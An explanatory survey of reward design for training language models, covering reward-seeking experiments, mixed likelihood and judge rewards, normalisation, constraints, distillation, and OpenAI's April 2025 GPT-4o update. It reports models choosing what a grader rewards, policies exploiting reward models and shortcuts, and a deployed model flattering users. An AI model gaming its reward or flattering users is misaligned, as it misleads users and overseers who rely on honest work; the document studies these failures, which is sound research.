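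The change in belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its level before fine-tuning, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. At the late checkpoint, the documents in which the grader rewards completion left the rate close to its previous level, and only the opposite set lowered it sharply. The late checkpoint often wrote in its chain of thought that it was choosing what the grader rewards.

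The trend was similar for harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Their preferences between the other authorities changed little. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared the unmodified gpt-oss-120b with versions that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the unmodified model and 86 for those trained to cheat.

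The grader in these documents scores code automatically, so the results aren't direct evidence about policies trained on an AI judge's verdicts. They also may not generalise to other models. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, and the effect did not replicate. The difference might come from the amount of reinforcement learning, the models' capabilities or how well the documents changed the models' beliefs, and one negative result isn't enough to tell which.

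Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The variety of training tasks may be one such pressure on reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* studies this with a toy model and hypothesises that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. When initial rarity and training variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where reward-seeking wins and where it doesn't is close to a straight line.

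Suppose training makes 10,000 updates, spread evenly across 10 kinds of task. A habit that works for only one kind is reinforced by about 1,000 updates. With 1,000 kinds of task, that falls to about 10. Reasoning about what the grader rewards is useful in every task, so all 10,000 updates can reinforce it in both cases. Using one AI judge for every task adds to this effect, because a phrase or tone that the judge scores highly will also be rewarded on every task, even if the policy never reasons about the judge.

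## Rewards that mix likelihood with other scores

A policy trained only on likelihood drifts towards short or predictable text, and a policy trained only on a judge's verdict can write anything that raises the verdict. Adding the two scores seems a natural compromise. The frozen language model's log-probability keeps the text fluent, and the other score supplies the goal. The mixed reward for a response y is then

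R(y) = a · log q(y) + b · s(y)

where q is the frozen scorer, s is the other score, and the developer chooses the weights a and b. The KL penalty in RLHF already contains a term like the first one, as a brake. Pan, Liang and Lin note that a reward for reasoning has to make up for sparse feedback on final answers, encourage faithful intermediate steps and discourage shortcuts all at once, so developers often have reasons to add further terms.

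### Three systems from 2016

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied the idea to melodies. They trained a small network to predict the next note in 30,000 songs and kept a frozen copy as the scorer. The reward for playing note a after the notes s was

r(s, a) = log p(a|s) + m(s, a) / c

where p is the frozen network's probability, m is a score from rules of music theory, and c sets the balance. They chose c = 0.5, which doubles the influence of the rules, because those melodies sounded best to them.

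The rules corrected most of the network's faults. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies to the original network's. Training on the rules alone lowered the average log-probability under the frozen network to −3.65, a probability of about one in 38. The policy had 38 options at each step, so it had lost nearly everything the network had learned from real songs. The version of the method with the highest likelihood wrote chaotic melodies with repeated notes, and listeners liked it less than the other two versions, although it also used a different learning algorithm.

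The sizes of the individual rule scores mattered too. The rules subtracted 100 points for an excessively repeated note but added only 3 for a melody with a unique highest or lowest note. After doubling, the penalty for one repeated note is as large as the log-probability lost on 55 notes at −3.65 each. The 3-point reward had little visible effect, and in one version the share of melodies with a unique highest note fell from 65% to 56%.

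Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other and rewarded each reply with

R = 0.25 · r₁ + 0.25 · r₂ + 0.5 · r₃

The term r₁ is high when a reply is unlikely to provoke one of eight dull answers, such as "I have no idea". The term r₂ is minus the logarithm of the cosine similarity between a speaker's consecutive turns, so it rewards saying something new. The coherence term r₃ is the per-token log-probability of the reply given the conversation, plus that of the previous turn given the reply.

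Judges preferred the resulting conversations in 72% of comparisons with a baseline that used only the coherence score, and preferred the baseline in 12%. For single replies the figures were 40% and 36%, so the extra terms mainly helped to keep a conversation going. In one example, the baseline's two speakers kept saying "See you later" to each other. The full reward compared only consecutive turns by the same speaker, so it still allowed some conversations to cycle through asking for a name and an age.

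The chatbot also sometimes changed the subject, which Li, Monroe and colleagues attribute to a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition. That trade-off can be steep under their formula. If the similarity between two turns falls from 0.5 to 0.01, r₂ rises by 3.9, adding 0.98 to the total reward. This offsets a fall of nearly 2 in r₃, enough to make up for a sevenfold increase in the reply's perplexity.

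Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, trained two translation models together. One model translated an English sentence x into a French sentence y, a frozen French language model scored y, and the other translation model tried to recover x. The reward was

r = 0.005 · log q(y) + 0.995 · log P(x|y)

where P is the probability that the other model gives to the original sentence. With all 12 million available sentence pairs, the method raised the BLEU score for English to French from 29.9 to 32.1. With a tenth of the pairs, it raised the score for French to English from 22.3 to 27.5.

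These gains are mostly evidence for the reconstruction term. If one translation's log-probability under the language model is 20 higher than another's, it gains only 0.1 in reward, so the fluency term mattered mainly when reconstruction scores were close. The researchers chose the fluency term's weight by cross-validation and published no results for other weights. One of the NIPS reviewers, who read a draft that gave the weight as 0.01, asked whether the reconstruction term was naturally larger or more useful. The heavy weight on reconstruction may have led the two models to learn some ways of recovering the original sentences that did not improve the translations. After training, sentences translated into French and back matched the originals far better (51.8 BLEU, up from 39.9), while the French itself improved by only 2.1 points.

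*Learning as Conversation* (2022) tests the effect of each reward term more clearly. Its chatbot became so incoherent when trained only to cover more information that it performed worse than the baseline. Training only for coherence made it uninformative. With both rewards, it lost some coverage but became much more coherent, and it beat the baseline.

### Scale

The effect of each weight in a mixed reward depends on how much the score it multiplies varies. Suppose the summed log-likelihoods of the responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 15, and a judge's scores, which run from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the two are independent and the developer adds them with equal weights, the variance of the total is 225 + 0.04, and likelihood accounts for 99.98% of it. A response that the judge rates one standard deviation above average gains 0.2, about as much as it would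 lose if the probability of a single token fell from 0.50 to 0.41.

A standard deviation of 15 in the summed log-probability is not unusual. At an average log-probability of −0.6 per token, a standard deviation of 25 tokens in response length is enough to produce it. The policy would then mostly learn to write short responses, regardless of the judge's scores.

Many training algorithms divide rewards by their standard deviation, but doing this after adding the scores doesn't balance them, because it scales both equally. Subtracting each score's average doesn't balance them either, because it changes a score's level but not its spread. *Zero-Shot Dual Machine Translation* (2018), which also combined a fluency score with reconstruction, subtracted each reward's batch average in this way.

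The direct remedy is to divide each score by its own standard deviation before adding them. In the example, each score then contributes half of the variance. But if the developer computes the standard deviation separately for each prompt, trivial differences can count as much as large ones. Judge scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.92 normalise to the same values as 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. Using a standard deviation measured over many prompts avoids this.

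Equal variance at the start also doesn't guarantee equal influence on the final policy, because training pushes the policy toward extreme scores. Suppose responses average 200 tokens, with a mean summed log-likelihood of −120 and a mean judge score of 0.5. If the scorer gives an empty response a probability of one in a thousand, its log-likelihood is −6.9, which is 7.5 standard deviations above the mean. The lowest possible judge score, 0, is only 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The policy should therefore still learn to write nothing, even though the developer balanced the two scores correctly.

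### Compensation

The empty response wins because a sum lets a large gain on one score offset a loss on the other. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. One response has a 90% chance of beating a reference response on each quality. Another has a 45% chance on one quality and a 99% chance on the other. Reward models trained on comparisons express these chances as log-odds, which add up to 4.39 for both responses. Training on the sum therefore doesn't favor the balanced response.

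Their remedy is to transform each reward before adding:

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here r is the reward model's score, r_ref is the score of a reference response that is good enough, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns log-odds into a probability. The transformed reward is the log-probability that the response beats the reference. Adding two such terms gives the log-probability that the response is good in both respects, provided the two judgements are independent for a given response. In the example, this probability is 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the other, so with a KL penalty of weight 1, training favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

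The transformation also limits the reward for improving responses that are already good, because a log-probability, unlike log-odds, barely rises once the chance of beating the reference is close to 1. A reward model is unlikely to rank very good responses reliably, so in that range the raw reward mostly amplifies the model's errors.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested this on a small PaLM 2 model with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine ordinary weighted sums. A response counted as a win if a larger evaluator scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum won more often, both in reinforcement learning and when they picked the best of up to 191 samples. The advantage was largest far from the starting model, where the policies trained on the ordinary sum had begun to exploit the reward models.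 In runs with a single reward, the transformation also reduced two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have missed errors it shared with them.

For helpfulness, the researchers used a separate reference for each prompt, which was an estimated high percentile of the starting model's rewards on that prompt. Using the same reference for every prompt gave worse results than no transformation.

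These experiments did not include a likelihood score, but the empty-response example suggests that the method would suit one. If we use the normalised scores from that example and take an average response as the reference, an average response scores −0.69 on each term. The empty response scores almost zero on the likelihood term, a gain of 0.69, but −2.58 on the judge term, a loss of 1.89, so it now scores lower overall than an average response. Fluent text loses little under this method, and text more predictable than usual gains little, which fits the finding that quality stops rising with likelihood beyond a certain point.

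### Shared errors

Adding a second score protects against errors in the first only if the two scores make different errors. If each score wrongly passes one bad response in 100, then one in 10,000 passes both when their errors are independent, but one in 100 does when their errors are the same. A frozen scorer and an AI judge are quite likely to share errors, since many judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, which means the sum counts likelihood twice.

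Jaques and colleagues had this problem in a second experiment, where a network generated the formulas of drug-like molecules as strings of characters. They combined the frozen network's log-probability with scores for chemical validity, ease of synthesis and other properties. The policy learned to repeat the one-letter molecule "N" or write long chains of carbon atoms ("CCCCC..."), so the researchers added penalties for both.

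After that, the share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%, and most of the rewarded properties improved. But a broader score for drug-likeness, which was also part of the reward, fell from 0.68 to 0.42 because the policy still tended to generate simple, carbon-rich molecules. Such molecules are more likely to be valid and score well on two of the chemical measures. The frozen network also gave carbon a very high probability, so the likelihood term reinforced this tendency, which it might have been expected to prevent.

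Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied over-optimisation in rewards that combine several reward models. They found that correlation between the component models strongly affects the point at which a higher score stops meaning a better response. A limit that is safe for one score in isolation may therefore not be safe in the mixture.

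### Weights that go out of date

Even a well-chosen weight can become wrong as the policy changes. In the earlier example, a developer could balance the two scores by multiplying the judge's score by 75, so that both have a standard deviation of 15. Suppose training then makes the responses more uniform in length, and the standard deviation of their log-likelihoods falls to 2 while the judge's stays the same. The judge's score now accounts for 98% of the variance in the combined reward. The fluency term has lost most of its influence at the same time as the policy's responses have become less like the text on which the developer tested the judge.

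A developer can avoid giving fluency a fixed weight by treating it as a constraint. Training then seeks the highest judge score among policies whose average log-likelihood stays above a threshold. The algorithm raises the constraint's weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, while the policy violates the constraint and lowers it, to zero if necessary, while the policy satisfies it. With a threshold of −1.2 per token, a policy at −1.5 would face a growing penalty, while a policy at −0.9 would gain nothing from becoming more predictable.

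Moskovitz and colleagues used this method to keep each reward model within the range where its score is still informative, and report better performance on their evaluations. The thresholds are hard to find, and Wang, Nagpal and colleagues point out that finding them requires access to the true quality of responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a reimplementation of the method. The researchers trained several policies to maximise the reward model's score without a KL penalty, compared each run with a gold model's scores, and used the most conservative of the turning points. Moskovitz and colleagues also propose a way to search for the thresholds within a single run.

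A developer could set both a lower and an upper limit on the likelihood score, since human text is neither garbled nor maximally predictable. If the limits apply only to the average score, however, a policy could meet them with bad text. A policy that writes half of its responses at a log-probability of −0.2 per token and half at −2.2 has an average of −1.2, although half of its text may be repetitive and the other half incoherent. Applying the limits to each response would prevent this.

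Sampling from a model can also keep the output likely under that model. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) steers a large model without training it. The large model generates several continuations of a text, a few tokens at a time. The search keeps those with the highest log-ratio of their probability under a small fine-tuned model to their probability under the same small model before fine-tuning. This raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.4% to 37.9%, although the small models' own win rates were only about 10%.

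Here the large model's probabilities keep the text fluent, although they are not part of the score. If the search picks one of four sampled continuations, no continuation can become more than four times as likely as it was under the large model. A garbled string with a probability of one in a million stays extremely rare, even if its log-ratio is very high. This protects against the main weakness of an unrestrained log-ratio reward, at least when the search considers few candidates. But small preferences add up over many steps, and the researchers warn that a more aggressive search can still over-optimise.

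### Correctness checks and teacher probabilities

When a program can check the final answer, the developer can count fluency only if the answer is correct. For example, a wrong answer could get a reward of 0 and a correct one 1 + 0.1f, where f is a fluency score between 0 and 1. Every correct answer then gets a higher reward than every wrong one, and fluency affects only the ranking among correct answers.

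*GeneralThinker* similarly prevents token scores from reversing the sign of a response's overall credit. A gate gives the policy nothing to learn from when every response to a prompt fails, so Tang and colleagues switched to the likelihood of the reference answer for those prompts.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, studied the effect of adding a correctness reward to distillation without a gate. Their teacher was a frozen copy of the starting model with the correct solution in its prompt. The training loss gave equal weight to the correctness reward and to the difference between the teacher's and the student's token probabilities. The researchers measured how much each part of the loss would change the student's weights, and divided the size of the change from the correctness reward by the size of the change from the teacher.

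The average of this gradient ratio ranged from 1,423 to 12,705 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correctness reward therefore overwhelmed the teacher's probabilities, the reverse of the example in which likelihood overwhelmed the judge. Part of the imbalance may come from a cap on the teacher's loss, because tokens on which the two models disagreed by more than the cap contributed nothing to the teacher's gradient.

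At such ratios, the student can move away from the teacher even though the objective includes staying close. With equal weights, this happens when the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is below −1/ratio. In the researchers' tests on Qwen models, the average cosine was −0.009, which is below the threshold of −0.0003 for a ratio of 3,400.

Jiang and colleagues propose rescaling the two signals at each token before combining them, then giving the teacher more weight where the signals agree. A "hard" gate sets the teacher's weight to zero wherever the signals conflict, while a "soft" gate only reduces it. The table shows results for the combination of model and dataset with the highest ratio, Llama-3.2-1B on the arithmetic problems of SVAMP, and for longer runs with Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A training reward of 1 would mean every answer was correct.

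| Training signal | Llama on SVAMP, final training reward | Qwen3 on GSM8K, step at which reward collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.072 | 412 |
| Plain mix | 0.000 | 221 |
| Mix with the two gradients balanced overall | 0.038 | 358 |
| Rescaled, hard gate | 0.488 | No collapse in 500 steps |
| Rescaled, soft gate | 0.822 | No collapse in 500 steps |

Training on correctness alone also failed on SVAMP, so mixing can't have caused the failure. The correctness gradient was 12,705 times as large as the teacher's, which made the plain mix almost the same as training on correctness alone. The improvement to 0.822 is striking, but the new method also rescales the correctness signal, and this may have stabilised training more than the teacher did. The teacher's weight was at most 5% in these runs.

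Other results suggest caution. On SVAMP, two other settings of the soft gate gave rewards of 0.456 and 0.609. The milder setting kept the teacher's weight between about 2% and 3%, compared with 1% to 4% in the best run. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain a 0.37 difference in reward, so chance probably played a large part. The learning rate also mattered. When the researchers allowed lower learning rates and picked each method's best checkpoint, training with correctness as the only reward reached 73.0% on the SVAMP test problems and the soft gate reached 75.0%. The difference is 12 problems out of 600, and the researchers picked the checkpoints by their accuracy on those same problems.

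The plain mix sometimes worked well. With Qwen3-1.7B on a set of science questions, where the ratio averaged 2,465, it reached a training reward of 0.919, compared with 0.741 for correctness alone and 0.775 for the soft gate. Jiang and colleagues suggest a ratio of about 5,000 as a warning level. But the Qwen3 run on GSM8K that collapsed at step 221 crossed this level only about 20 steps earlier, so someone who measured the ratio only at the start of training could have missed the danger.

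### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of a mixed reward in a deployed system is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, though it did not involve a likelihood reward. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

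Adding a new term can weaken the main reward's influence even if the existing weights stay the same. If the new term varies as much as the main reward and is independent of it, the main reward's share of the total variance falls from 100% to 50%. The problem is worse when users tend to reward agreement, because high user ratings can then offset a flattering answer's lower score on the main reward. OpenAI did not publish the weights or a comparison run without the user ratings, so the size of the ratings' contribution is unknown.

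Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Its release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and a trial that relies on users' reactions is a weak check on a reward based on the same kind of reaction.
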